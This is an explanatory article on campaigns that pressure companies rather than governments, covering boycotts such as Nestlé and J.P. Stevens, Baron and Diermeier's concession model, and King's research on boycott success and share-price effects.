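# Campaigns that pressure companies instead of governments

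## What it means to pressure a company instead of a government

Private politics means pressuring a company to change its conduct without going through government. A group that objects to how a company logs its timber or treats its workers threatens the company's sales, credit or reputation, and offers to stop if the company changes. Public politics, the more familiar route, works through legislatures, regulators and courts. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) set out the subject for economists and defined it as conflict and its resolution "without reliance on the law or government".

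Groups usually pressure a company through a corporate campaign, an organised effort that makes a demand and backs it with a threat, a reward or both. In practice campaigns rely mostly on threats, because a group can do a company real damage, whereas its praise sells few products and a seal of approval needs auditing every year. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, use "corporate campaign" only for direct pressure on the company, and call pressure through its customers or suppliers a "market campaign". The union organisers who made the term popular used it largely for pressure through banks and boardrooms, so using it for both direct and indirect pressure causes less confusion.

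### Why activists go to the company

Campaigners often turn to companies after a legislature has blocked them. In 2002 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, failed to get the Senate to raise fuel-economy standards for cars, and its director said "we're going now to the customers". Michael Brune, who then ran the Rainforest Action Network, which is best known for campaigning against companies, said that companies responded to public opinion more readily than certain legislatures did. His view has some support in *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014), which repeats the observation that the United States had enacted no major environmental statute since the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Activism of this kind is also more common in the United States than in Europe, where public regulation remains the more usual tool, as *Private Politics and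 Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) points out.

Another reason to pressure companies is that their goods may be made abroad, where the customers' own government has little power and the government that does have power may be weak or corrupt. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,000 garment workers, activists and the press targeted the Western brands that bought from it, and more than 70 companies signed an agreement on building safety. A retailer's contracts can bind suppliers in countries where its own government's laws don't apply. Walmart had over 10,000 suppliers in China at the time, and it could decide what packaging or factory conditions it would accept from them.

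Companies can also act faster than governments, since they can change a purchasing rule without a vote. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained that lobbying a government "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied". But campaigns against companies can also take years. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and that it spent eight years campaigning against two Mitsubishi companies with little prospect of significant change.

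A company may keep breaking a good law if the penalties are small enough. J.P. Stevens, the second-largest American textile company, fought off a union drive that began in 1963. *Organizing a Labor Law Violator* reports that between 1965 and 1976 the authorities cited Stevens for labour-law violations in fifteen cases, and that it paid about $1.3 million in back pay to some 300 workers and carried on as before. In the late 1970s the union added a boycott and a corporate campaign, run by the organiser Ray Rogers. He targeted the outside connections of the company's directors and tried, as Southern Changes' *J.P. Stevens Workers Seek ‘Some of the Harvest’* described it at the time, to cut Stevens off from the financial community. In October 1980 the company signed its first union contracts, which covered more than 3,000 workers at ten plants. Corporate Campaign, the organisation that Rogers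 went on to run, says that his strategy has been widely credited, but it is not a neutral source. The contract is better evidence that the campaign hurt Stevens, because the company insisted on a clause, quoted in an article that Corporate Campaign republished, in which the union promised never again to run a "corporate campaign" against it or to restrict its credit.

Private and public politics overlap more than their definitions imply. Some of the Bangladesh agreements were contracts that a court can enforce. Gilding's own plan ended with companies pressuring governments. In many campaigns, part of the threat to a company is that the publicity will attract politicians.

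### The parties and the channels

The target is the company whose conduct campaigners want to change. A secondary target is a buyer, lender, insurer or advertiser that they press because the target depends on it. The Rainforest Action Network wanted Boise Cascade, a timber company, to stop logging old-growth forest, but few people had knowingly bought anything from Boise Cascade. So the group pressed Kinko's, the copy-shop chain, and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, which had brands to protect. In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019) likewise conclude from theory that an activist does better to press a consumer-facing company that cares about its reputation than the supplier that does the harm.

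A campaign group relies on the public, as customers, donors and volunteers, to carry out its threats, so a group that cannot hold the public's interest has little leverage. Rival companies matter because a target that concedes may take on costs that they do not. When Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over its lending, its chief executive offered to call two other banks and urge them to do the same. The government is not a party to the dispute, though either side may try to involve it.

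Pressure reaches a target through several channels:

- Customers can boycott the company, which means that they refuse to buy until it concedes.
- Corporate buyers can cancel orders or write new conditions into their contracts.
- Banks and insurers can refuse the loans and the cover without which a project cannot go ahead.
- Shareholders can file proposals, vote against directors or sell their shares.
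- Advertisers can withdraw their spending from a broadcaster, publisher or online platform.
- Staff can protest or refuse work, and students can turn away the company's recruiters.
- The press and social media can carry criticism that damages the company's reputation with all of these groups at once.

Abito and colleagues (2014) call damage to reputation the most common form of harm. The Rainforest Action Network even avoided the word "boycott" because it had concluded that it could rarely show a company that sales had fallen.

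### A short history

People pressured companies long before anyone had a theory of it. The colonists who threw tea into Boston harbour in 1773 were attacking the East India Company's cargo as well as Parliament's tax. In 1791, after Parliament rejected a bill against the slave trade, British abolitionists urged households to give up sugar that slaves had grown. The modern form took shape in the 1970s, when church groups and activists objected to how Nestlé and other companies sold infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had only dirty water to mix it with. As Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* recounts, they first tried shareholder resolutions and a lawsuit, with few tangible results, and on July 4, 1977 a new group called INFACT began a national boycott of Nestlé in the United States. Nestlé was the largest seller of formula and also made coffee and other household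 goods that shoppers could easily refuse. In the same years, the union fought J.P. Stevens, and opponents of apartheid pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and pressed banks to stop lending there.

From the 1990s professional groups did this as permanent work, with paid staff and a list of targets. The Rainforest Action Network, with an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million, planned to run no more than three campaigns at a time. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, divides the development into four stages. Activists first worked through government, during the wave of American regulation in the 1970s. When regulation slowed, they turned to companies. When some companies proved too hard to hurt directly, they turned to those companies' suppliers and customers. Finally, many companies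 began to change their practices early to avoid becoming targets, sometimes with a campaign group as adviser. In practice the stages overlapped (the union was already pressuring Stevens's bankers in 1978), but the last stage did affect world trade. By 2013 private certification schemes governed an estimated 14 per cent of the world's temperate forests and 7 per cent of its fisheries.

### Concession, follow-through and harm

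When a campaign group announces a victory, it may mean a concession, follow-through or a change in the harm itself. A concession is a company's public agreement to all or part of the demand. If the company promises future conduct, usually by a date, the concession is a pledge, and follow-through is the share of the pledge that the company has carried out and that outsiders can check. The change in the harm is the difference in pollution, injuries, animal suffering or whatever else led people to start the campaign. King (2016), in *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism*, calls a change in corporate practice or policy an incremental but key step for many movements. That is about right, since such a change can be necessary without being enough to reduce the harm.

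A campaign's concession rate, follow-through and actual effect can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that tanneries along a river discharge 1,000 tonnes of untreated waste a year. A campaign group asks five shoe brands to promise that within three years they will buy only from tanneries that treat their waste. All five agree, so the concession rate is 100 per cent. Together they buy a fifth of the polluting tanneries' leather, so the pledges cover at most 200 tonnes of waste. Three years later, two brands that account for half of that volume have moved their orders, and the other three have published nothing. Follow-through is 50 per cent by volume, or 100 tonnes. But the two brands moved to tanneries that already treated their waste and had no spare capacity. Those tanneries' former customers, who had promised nothing, went to the polluters instead. One polluting tannery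 fails to replace all its lost orders and cuts production slightly, so the river receives 990 tonnes a year instead of 1,000.

Without anyone lying, the group can report five wins out of five and two brands can show clean supply chains, while the harm has fallen by 1 per cent. Each figure has a different denominator: the companies asked, the volume pledged and the total waste. Organisation scholars call a gap between policy and practice, or between practice and its purpose, "decoupling". *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a research review, describes growing pressure on organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. That pressure helps with the three brands that did nothing, but not with the two that did exactly what they had promised.

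In the Nestlé boycott, the company's concession was separate from its compliance and from the end of the campaign. Nestlé conceded in January 1984. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that the agreement rested on Nestlé's compliance with an international marketing code of the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and that the two sides had settled four remaining issues in secret talks. The campaigners suspended the boycott for six months while they watched what the company did. According to the Commons Library, they ended it on October 4, 1984. *Action for Corporate Accountability*, a guide to the archive of one of the groups, records that INFACT still did not believe Nestlé would comply without continued pressure, and paid for a programme to monitor it abroad.

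Follow-through was poor, at least on the campaigners' own evidence. Activists renewed the boycott in 1988, chiefly over free and cheap supplies of formula to hospitals, and WABA, an alliance of breastfeeding groups, says monitoring showed that Nestlé and the other manufacturers were breaking almost every provision of the code. More than thirty years after the settlement, Save the Children's *Don't Push It* still called the industry's compliance "a lamentable record". *Nestlé*, a page by Corporate Accountability (formerly INFACT), credits the boycott with saving millions of infant lives. That may be true, but neither a signed agreement nor a count of code violations could establish it. That would require estimates of how many mothers would have used formula without the boycott, and how many of their children would have died.

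### Why success is hard to measure

Counting the wins among past campaigns is an unreliable way to measure how often companies concede, because two problems bias the count in opposite directions.

Records of campaign wins miss some concessions. A company that fears a campaign may change its practices before anyone has named it, and it has no reason to announce why. Lowe's agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's demands before the group had run any advertisements against it. If the company had moved a year sooner and said nothing, the campaign's records would show no win. Baron suggests in his 2016 paper that this effect of the threat may exceed the effect of visible campaigns, because activists can threaten many more companies than they can attack.

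Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, found some evidence that companies respond when activists attack a rival. They followed the 350 largest British companies and looked at how each responded to attacks on others in its industry over environmental issues, controlling for attacks on the company itself. Companies in the middle third of their industry's environmental ranking improved by about 5.8 points on a 100-point score two years after the attack (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 9.7). Those in the top and bottom thirds showed no response. Amer and Bonardi's explanation is that extra effort protects a company's reputation against a future attack but also makes the company more visible and so a more attractive target, and that the protection outweighs the added risk only for companies in the middle. The direction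 of the finding is more reliable than its size. Across all companies, the result is clear when they count how many rivals activists attacked, but weak when they record only whether any attack took place. The outcome is also a rating rather than a measured fall in pollution.

The second distortion arises because campaigners pick targets they expect to beat. Baron and Diermeier point out that the observable campaigns are therefore mostly those against companies likely to respond. Opponents of such campaigns see the same pattern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Trends in Union Corporate Campaigns* warns that the more a company depends on its reputation, the more vulnerable it is. A success rate drawn from past campaigns thus describes companies that experienced campaigners thought they could beat, and it will overstate the odds of success against a company chosen because it does the most damage.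 It may also credit campaigns with changes that took little pressure to obtain. Kinko's pledged quickly because it judged the demand consistent with its own environmental policy, so it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed to the pledge.

Researchers have known for some time that a campaign can look more effective than it was because activists chose an easy target. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, one of the first statistical studies in the field, used a dataset of environmental campaigns against American companies from 1988 to 2003 to examine which companies activists selected and how those companies responded. Comparing each target with a similar company that nobody attacked, the natural remedy, can add an error in the opposite direction. If Amer and Bonardi are right, the similar company was watching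 and may have changed too, which would make the campaign look weaker than it was. Both errors can be present in the same comparison, and campaign records don't show which is larger.

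## Predicting whether a company will give in

Past win rates are a poor guide to how a particular company will respond, so a campaigner has to work out what that company stands to lose. Baron and Diermeier treat a campaign as a bargain in which the company concedes if doing so would leave it with more profit than refusing.

### The demand, the reward and the harm

In the basic version of the theory the group moves first and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer: a reward if the company meets the demand, and harm if it does not. The reward may be no more than a promise not to target the company again. If π stands for profit, r for the reward and h for the harm, the company concedes when

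π(new practices) + r ≥ π(old practices) − h

A company concedes when the profit it would give up is no larger than the threatened harm plus the promised reward. Whether or not it concedes, it usually ends up worse off than if the group had never appeared, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion.

Some companies refuse on principle even when conceding would be cheaper. Baron and Diermeier call these companies recalcitrant and the rest responsive. A campaign group doesn't know which kind it faces, so they write p for the probability that the target is responsive. The group delivers the reward only if the company concedes, and the harm only if it refuses. The group therefore risks little by making a large threat against a company that will probably concede, because it will seldom have to carry the threat out. In their worked example, if reward and harm are equally costly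 to deliver, the group's best threat is as large as the reward when p is 0.5 and four times as large when p is 0.8.

The group also demands the most that a responsive company will accept. A group with more leverage therefore asks for more, but in this basic version it doesn't win more often, because every responsive company accepts and every recalcitrant company refuses.

Groups use the same calculation to choose their targets. They gain most from a company that is likely to respond, can change cheaply and is easy to hurt. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors as the American carmaker to target in its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors had many, and Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes.

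### What makes a threat credible

Carrying out a threat costs money, so once a company has refused, the group might do better to move on. But news coverage of the punishment helps the group raise funds, and future targets will notice whether it kept its word. Groups run many more campaigns than most companies face, so they have more opportunity to build a reputation for persistence. They still need enough money and staff to persist, however. Michael Brune expected half the Rainforest Action Network's staff to leave before the Ford campaign ended.

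Some indirect evidence suggests that a group's record matters. In *NGO Activism* (2024), Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith studied 2,500 campaigns and found that groups were six times more likely to launch one on the date of the target's annual meeting. This brought publicity but did not affect the votes at that meeting. As groups built their reputations, they changed their timing to influence the votes. This suggests established groups try for more direct influence, though it doesn't show that companies concede to them more often.

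The company must also believe that the group will stop if it concedes. Baron and Diermeier find that a company fights if it expects the group to use a victory to extract as much as it can. If the group can commit to asking for less, a responsive company concedes at once. But even a group that keeps its promises can't bind other groups. After Starbucks accommodated moderate groups, more radical ones targeted it.

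### A simplified rule

For practical purposes the theory reduces to a rule. A company concedes when

c + l ≤ q·h + r

Here c is the cost of complying, and l is the competitive cost, meaning the profit the company loses to rivals that do not make the same change. q is the chance that the campaign does its harm, h is the size of that harm, and r is the reward. This simplified version of Baron and Diermeier's theory splits the profit the company gives up into two parts and allows for campaigns that fail.

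Suppose that complying would cost a company $20 million and that it would also lose $10 million to rivals. If it refuses, the campaign has a 40 per cent chance of doing it $100 million of harm, and it misses a reward worth $2 million. Complying costs $30 million (20 + 10) and refusing costs an expected $42 million (0.4 × 100 + 2), so the company complies. If it would lose $25 million to rivals instead, complying would cost $45 million and the company would refuse.

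The company refuses only by a narrow margin. It would concede if q were 0.44 instead of 0.40, and few campaigners can estimate q that precisely. The rule is more useful for identifying which term keeps a company from conceding than for predicting whether it will. In this example, the company would still refuse if the reward doubled to $4 million, but it would concede if the competitive cost fell modestly.

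The rule also leaves out the cost of resisting, which in Baron and Diermeier's fuller model includes what the company spends on the fight and the harm it suffers while the fight lasts. If resisting cost the company just $5 million, refusing would cost $47 million in total and it would concede after all. The rule also ignores the risk that conceding will attract further demands, which is a reason to refuse.

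In Baron and Diermeier's fuller model, q = θh/(θh + f), where θ is the public's sympathy for the cause, h is the size of the threat, and f is how hard the company fights. If f is one and a half times θh, for example, q is 0.4. A larger threat raises q directly, but it also makes the company fight harder, which lowers q. If each extra unit of resistance costs the same, the two effects cancel. In that case, a group that wants better odds needs a more popular cause or a company that finds fighting expensive.

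The terms are hard to separate in practice. Baron and Diermeier cite research by Monroe Friedman, a historian of boycotts, who found that campaigns against animal testing by People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals succeeded with cosmetics companies and failed with pharmaceutical companies. They attribute the difference to how much more easily the public can take part in a campaign against cosmetics. But drug companies probably also had more to lose by giving up animal tests, so the cosmetics companies may have faced a higher q·h, a lower c or both.

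### Why an industry-wide demand is easier to accept

If only one retailer pays more for its timber, it has to raise its prices or accept a smaller margin, and its rivals can take some of its customers. If all retailers pay more, customers can't switch to a cheaper one. An industry-wide demand therefore lowers l even though c stays the same.

In the example above, suppose that the competitive cost, l, falls in proportion to the share of rivals' sales facing the same demand. If rivals with 60 per cent of those sales accept, l falls from $25 million to $10 million. The company refused when conceding would cost $45 million and refusing $42 million. Conceding would now cost only $30 million, so the company concedes, although the group has not increased its threat. Michael Klein, a board member of the Rainforest Action Network, argued that companies could still thrive if the playing field was level.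 Baron and Diermeier reply that higher costs for every company still mean less investment and fewer companies, so an industry may jointly resist a demand that its members would each accept on their own.

Threatening a whole industry is also harder than threatening one company. Few motorists can give up petrol, for example, but they can easily avoid one brand. A group that attacks every company at once may therefore lower q·h along with l. Many groups instead make the same demand of every company but campaign against one at a time. The first target can then expect to lose little business to its rivals if it thinks they will be targeted next. The Rainforest Action Network asked each successive target to do more than the last, which could give the first company to concede an advantage.

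The network's campaign over bank lending gives this idea mixed support. Citigroup resisted for three years before conceding. Bank of America then conceded immediately, as one would expect once its largest rival had accepted similar costs, but JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. Even Bank of America may have conceded because Citigroup's defeat showed that the network could win, rather than because the competitive cost had fallen.

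Companies can reduce their competitive cost by acting together, but this also lets the industry write the standard. Over 90 per cent of the members of the American forest products industry, for example, joined the industry's own Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

### Companies that change before a campaign

A company can try to avoid a campaign by changing its practices early, and a smaller change than the campaign would demand is often enough. In Baron and Diermeier's example, a group that thinks a company is 80 per cent likely to concede will accept 40 per cent of the change it would otherwise have demanded, because the smaller change is certain and the group doesn't have to pay for a campaign.

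Changing early to avoid a campaign works only if the company trusts the group to leave it alone afterwards. Otherwise the group can accept the change and then campaign for more, and a company that foresees this has no reason to change early. If a group can afford only one campaign, each company needs only to be a less attractive target than its rivals. The companies may then compete to improve until further change would cost as much as the harm they fear from a campaign.

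Baron's 2016 model extends this reasoning to a whole market, in which citizens fund activists and companies differ in how vulnerable they are. A company has to choose its practices before it knows whether a group will target it. To avoid being targeted, it must change enough that a group considering it would decide not to campaign. A very vulnerable company has to make a large, expensive change to deter groups, because they expect to gain more by targeting it. Some of these companies take the risk and change only enough to make a campaign less likely to succeed. The least vulnerable companies do nothing. Campaigns therefore still happen, even though everyone expects them.

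As a hypothetical example, suppose each company has a one-in-ten chance of facing a campaign. A moderately vulnerable company would lose $60 million in a campaign but could prevent it by spending $5 million. Its expected loss is $6 million, so it spends the money. A very vulnerable company would lose $80 million, but prevention would cost $12 million. Its expected loss is $8 million, so it doesn't spend the money. If the chance of a campaign rises to one in five, its expected loss doubles to $16 million and it pays for prevention too.

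Baron predicts that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns, because companies change early to avoid them. A group that runs fewer campaigns than it used to is therefore not necessarily losing influence. Baron (2014) also models companies that change early because they fear regulation.

### Reputation over time

A campaign may also change a company's conduct without any deal. Abito and colleagues model a company and an activist over three periods, in which the activist makes no explicit demand. The company can spend money to reduce a harm, which makes its reputation more likely to rise. The activist can campaign, which makes the company's reputation more likely to fall. A better reputation brings more profit, but each improvement adds less than the one before.

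Suppose that a company earns $100 million with a poor reputation, $110 million with a fair one and $116 million with a good one. If its reputation is fair and it faces no campaign, a successful effort to raise its reputation a step is worth $6 million. Now suppose that a campaign has an even chance of lowering its reputation a step. Half the time the effort still gains $6 million, and half the time it prevents a $10 million loss. The effort is now worth $8 million on average, so the company does more to improve its reputation.

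Because of the same diminishing returns, a company with a good reputation is tempted to do less. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2016) call this coasting on its reputation in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*. Even an activist who gets no satisfaction from hurting a company has a reason to do it, because a company with a weaker reputation works harder to repair it. A group that praises a company lavishly after a concession may therefore reduce its incentive to keep improving.

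These conclusions assume that improving a company's reputation brings diminishing returns. If each improvement brought more profit than the last, the activist would do better to help the company build its reputation. In the model, a campaign is most likely to benefit society when the harm is serious and cheap to reduce, and when the activist isn't so passionate that the company spends more on the problem than the improvement is worth.

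### What the theory leaves out

These models treat a company as a single decision-maker trying to maximise profit. The bargaining model includes all other reasons for refusing in p, the chance that the company is responsive. But p is often what a campaigner most needs to know. In the research that Amer and Bonardi review, a company's response also depended on its culture, its ability to make the change, and its managers' political views and sympathy with the issue. Some managers misunderstood what the activists wanted.

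A company's past behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it will give in, because companies have a reason to look tougher than they are. Baron and Diermeier show that a responsive company may fight shareholder resolutions or sue regulators to seem stubborn. The threat of activism can therefore make some companies more combative.

The models also include little about staff, who can harm a company by leaving or protesting if it refuses, and can argue for the change from inside. When the Rainforest Action Network targeted Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, managers used the employee newsletter to defend its forestry. They evidently thought employees might be listening to the critics.

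Managers also make mistakes. Before its 2005 annual meeting, Weyerhaeuser banned questions from the floor because it expected activists to attend. The press reported that the company was stifling speech, and the activists disrupted the meeting anyway. The chief executive admitted his mistake and promised to take questions in future. Such mistakes can increase the harm a campaign does to a company, and no earlier estimate of that harm would have predicted the increase.

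### How well the predictions have held up

In 2005, Baron and Diermeier knew of no systematic studies of activist campaigns. Of the theory's predictions, researchers have since tested those about targets most directly. According to Baron, several studies found that activists choose vulnerable companies. Lenox and Eesley found that environmental activists tended to target companies with higher greenhouse gas emissions, according to Abito and colleagues. King and McDonnell (2015), whom Amer and Bonardi cite, found that companies that cultivated a responsible image became more likely to be targeted. This fits the theory's idea that goodwill can mark a company as likely to concede.

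There is also evidence that companies change before a campaign targets them. Baron and Diermeier cite work by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), who found that companies cut toxic emissions further than the law required, and cut them most in states with many environmentalists. But environmentalists also vote, so the companies may have feared new laws more than campaigns. Amer and Bonardi's study of British companies tests the response to campaigns more directly. It found that the worst performers did not respond to attacks on their rivals, so a visible victory over a rival may not move them.

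The evidence on harm is more limited. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) cites research by Brendel and colleagues on companies that campaign groups had accused of exaggerating their environmental or social record. The companies' stock returns and carbon emissions both fell. An online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) found that larger threats from a confrontational group led to higher offers to a cooperative one. Both results fit the prediction that companies respond to harm, though an online experiment differs considerably from a real boardroom decision.

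None of these studies tests the concession rule itself. To do that, a researcher would need to know how much the company expected conceding to cost and how likely it thought the campaign was to hurt it, and companies have good reason to keep both estimates from campaigners.

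## Choosing the company and the demand

Campaigners don't know how much harm a company expects from a campaign, but they can find out which companies have conceded before and what those companies had in common. Most of the statistical evidence concerns consumer boycotts in the United States, and much of it comes from Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University. King (2008) used newspaper reports of boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to work out why some companies gave in and others didn't. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) studied which boycotts from the same period hurt share prices and attracted press coverage.

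### How often boycotts succeed

For the 2011 paper, King's assistants searched five national newspapers for the word "boycott" and kept the boycotts of publicly traded companies. They found 133 boycotts of 189 companies. Religious grievances motivated 23 per cent of the boycotts, racial discrimination 13 per cent and environmental harm 11 per cent. King counted a company as conceding if, within six months, it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands.

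The usual figure for success is about a quarter, but summaries of King's research differ on whether this refers to boycotts or to the companies boycotted. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that 25 per cent of boycotts produced a concession, while Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, reports that 25 per cent of boycotted companies conceded. The two rates can differ widely when a boycott has several targets. If one of three boycotted retailers gives in, the boycott has won a concession, but only a third of the companies have conceded.

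A six-month limit makes boycotts look weaker than they are, because it would class Nestlé, which held out for six and a half years, and Citigroup, which held out for three, as refusals. The newspaper search makes boycotts look stronger, because it misses those too obscure for the national press, which probably fail more often. Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* notes that campaigners tend to downplay or obscure their failures, so their own records would be a worse source. A quarter is therefore a rough guide to the chance that a boycott prominent enough for national news will win a promise fairly soon, but it doesn't measure whether the company keeps that promise.

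### What the companies that conceded had in common

The 2008 study found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage. The effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently fallen, and companies with declining sales were also more likely to give in. The reputation finding fits the theory of Abito and colleagues, in which a company with a weaker reputation has more to lose from a further fall.

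Even the most prominent boycotts in King's 2011 data received few articles. After the article that announced the boycott, the average target received 0.59 more in the five newspapers, and no target received more than six. King stopped counting articles once a company conceded, so quick victories had little time to attract coverage, and the true effect of coverage may be larger than he found. But reporters may prefer to follow boycotts that already look likely to win, which would make coverage seem more powerful than it is.

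An appendix to the 2011 paper tests other features of the boycott and the company. Companies conceded more often when they had more spare cash and when a public figure, such as a politician or an actor, had endorsed the boycott. They conceded less often when the boycott had several targets and when a small organisation, rather than a large one, had called it. The size of the company made no clear difference. These results are useful only for their direction, because the table probably contains an error. Its measures of fit are far outside the range that this type of model can produce from 177 cases.

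Large groups have an advantage partly because reporters know them. Boycotts by organisations with at least 4,000 members received further coverage at more than ten times the rate of boycotts by informal groups. Endorsement by a public figure roughly quadrupled the rate, and a demonstration about doubled it. In 2000 a grassroots organisation of parents of murdered children boycotted Benetton, the Italian fashion company, over advertisements featuring prisoners on death row. It couldn't keep the story in the news, and the brand suffered almost no harm. A small group would do well to find a larger partner or a famous supporter before announcing a campaign.

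Research on a wider set of requests to companies has had similar results. According to the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to demands on issues the public appears to consider legitimate.

A campaign's outcome depends on a combination of conditions. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) compared corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that identifies combinations of conditions that lead to the same result. Extensive protest helped campaigners when the target was highly visible and they also had either supportive government action or significant media scrutiny. The study found several combinations that led to success and several that led to outcomes that suited the company. Copying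 one element of a successful campaign, such as its protests, may therefore fail if that element worked only because a regulator was already investigating.

### Why famous companies attract campaigns

Campaigners are much more likely to boycott companies with good reputations. King compared boycotted companies with the 500 largest public companies in the United States, measuring reputation by *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the most admired companies. His estimates imply that being in the top group of that ranking would raise a company's chance of facing a boycott from 1 per cent to about 12 per cent. One earlier boycott would raise it from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Size made no clear difference after he accounted for reputation.

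Attacking an admired company brings publicity. Boycotts of companies in the top group received 4.4 times as much further coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. But those companies were no more likely to concede, even though King argues, in Kellogg School's account, that a company with a high reputation is "better off conceding early" than letting the coverage build up. Admired companies may have felt safe because investors trusted them at first. When campaigners announced a boycott, the share prices of companies in the top group held up about 2.6 percentage points better than those of unranked companies.

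Soule (2021), in slides for a debate on activism, lists three things to look for in a target: visibility, hypocrisy and receptivity. Visibility and hypocrisy help a campaign get into the news. Receptivity, or how open the company is to the demand, matters more for whether it gives in, but is harder to see from outside. King's two studies together suggest looking for a well-known company whose reputation has recently suffered, because it is prominent enough to interest reporters and has less goodwill left to protect it.

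A group can still have good reasons to target a famous company that will probably refuse. The publicity may help the group raise funds or bring the issue to politicians' attention. The group should then judge the campaign by those results and not expect the company's fame to produce a concession.

### Whether boycotts work by cutting sales

In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", though most people assume that boycotts work by reducing sales. Shoppers buy out of habit, and people who denounce a company may keep buying from it. Often the boycotters were never its customers. King's example is a boycott of the fried-chicken chain KFC by People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, whose supporters are unlikely to eat there anyway.

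Some campaigns have clearly cut sales. In 1960 black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat at lunch counters that refused to serve them, and many white customers stayed away. A manager at one of the stores, Woolworth's, reported that the protests had cost it about $200,000 and that its profits for the year had halved. Woolworth's and other stores eventually agreed to integrate. But the students had two advantages over a national boycott that relies on millions of separate shopping decisions. They occupied the seats as well as asking people to shop elsewhere, and they concentrated their protest on a few shops in one town.

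A boycott can also provoke a "buycott", in which people who side with the company buy more from it. Research summarised in NIM Marketing Intelligence Review (2021) found that when companies take political stances, boycotts die down sooner than support from customers who agree. Campaigners on a divisive issue therefore risk gaining the company loyal customers. This is another reason to choose a demand that most of the public already considers fair.

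If boycotts seldom reduce sales, they must do harm in some other way. King's 2011 paper looks for it in share prices, using an event study. This method estimates how a share normally moves with the market and then measures how far it departs from that on the day of the event:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's actual return on the day and Rm is the market's. α and β describe the share's usual relationship to the market, which King estimated from the previous 239 days. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, so the share usually rises by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of the announcement but the share rises by only 0.7 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.5 per cent.

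King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. They averaged −0.46 per cent, a loss of $92 million for a company worth $20 billion. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points, so in any one case the effect is hard to distinguish from the ordinary movement of the share. The share-price reaction also reflects only investors' guess at what the boycott will cost. Who ran the boycott, and whether they held a demonstration, made no detectable difference to this first reaction, but larger companies lost more and those with spare cash lost less.

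When a boycott returned to the news after little earlier coverage, the company's share price barely moved, but each earlier article made the reaction to a new one worse by about 0.7 percentage points. The Kellogg School's summary describes this as an average fall of 0.7 per cent for every day of coverage, which leaves out the way the harm builds up. The estimate comes from about 120 cases, and few boycotts received enough coverage to show the full effect, so the pattern is more believable than the exact figure.

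Share prices also react to protests. In earlier work, King and Soule examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. In the 26 days around a protest, the target's share price fell by an average of 1 per cent relative to expectations, or 0.4 per cent after they excluded protests that coincided with other major company news. Protests about labour and consumer issues lowered share prices considerably more than protests about other subjects. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference. Investors seem to have cared more about what they learned about the company from a protest than about its size.

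In King's 2011 analysis, companies whose shares had fallen seemed somewhat more likely to concede, but the link weakened once he took press coverage into account, so the fall itself may not be what persuades a company. Coverage may lead to concessions partly by lowering the share price and partly because executives dislike the publicity itself. Whether the articles were favourable or hostile to the company made no difference.

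A boycott can succeed without hurting sales. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, boycotted Disney over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Local politicians endorsed the boycott and five newspapers covered it. Disney's sales remained strong, but its share price fell about 3.5 per cent below the expected level. The company then announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions, and the group ended the boycott.

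A boycott that damages a company's reputation can change how people outside the boycott treat the company. Boycotted companies have given less money to politicians' campaigns, and politicians have returned a larger share of those donations. The evidence is less consistent on whether boycotts make risk analysts see a company as riskier. Soule's slides include boycotts among the tactics that raise a company's perceived environmental risk. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that protests and boycotts were associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perceptions of risk. King's explanation, in CFI.co's *The Price of Pollution* (2013), is that chief executives may respond to boycotts so quickly that boycotts do less to raise a company's long-term risk.

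If a boycott harms a company through publicity, the group behind it needs a story that reporters will return to more than it needs a large number of people to stop buying. It also needs less competition for attention. By 2017 King was wondering whether the number of boycotts had diluted their effect, and he suggested that companies might do better to wait until the news moved on. His data come from a period when a few newspapers largely decided what counted as national news. Social media make it easier for any group to start a boycott, including those competing for the same attention.

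### One company or the whole industry

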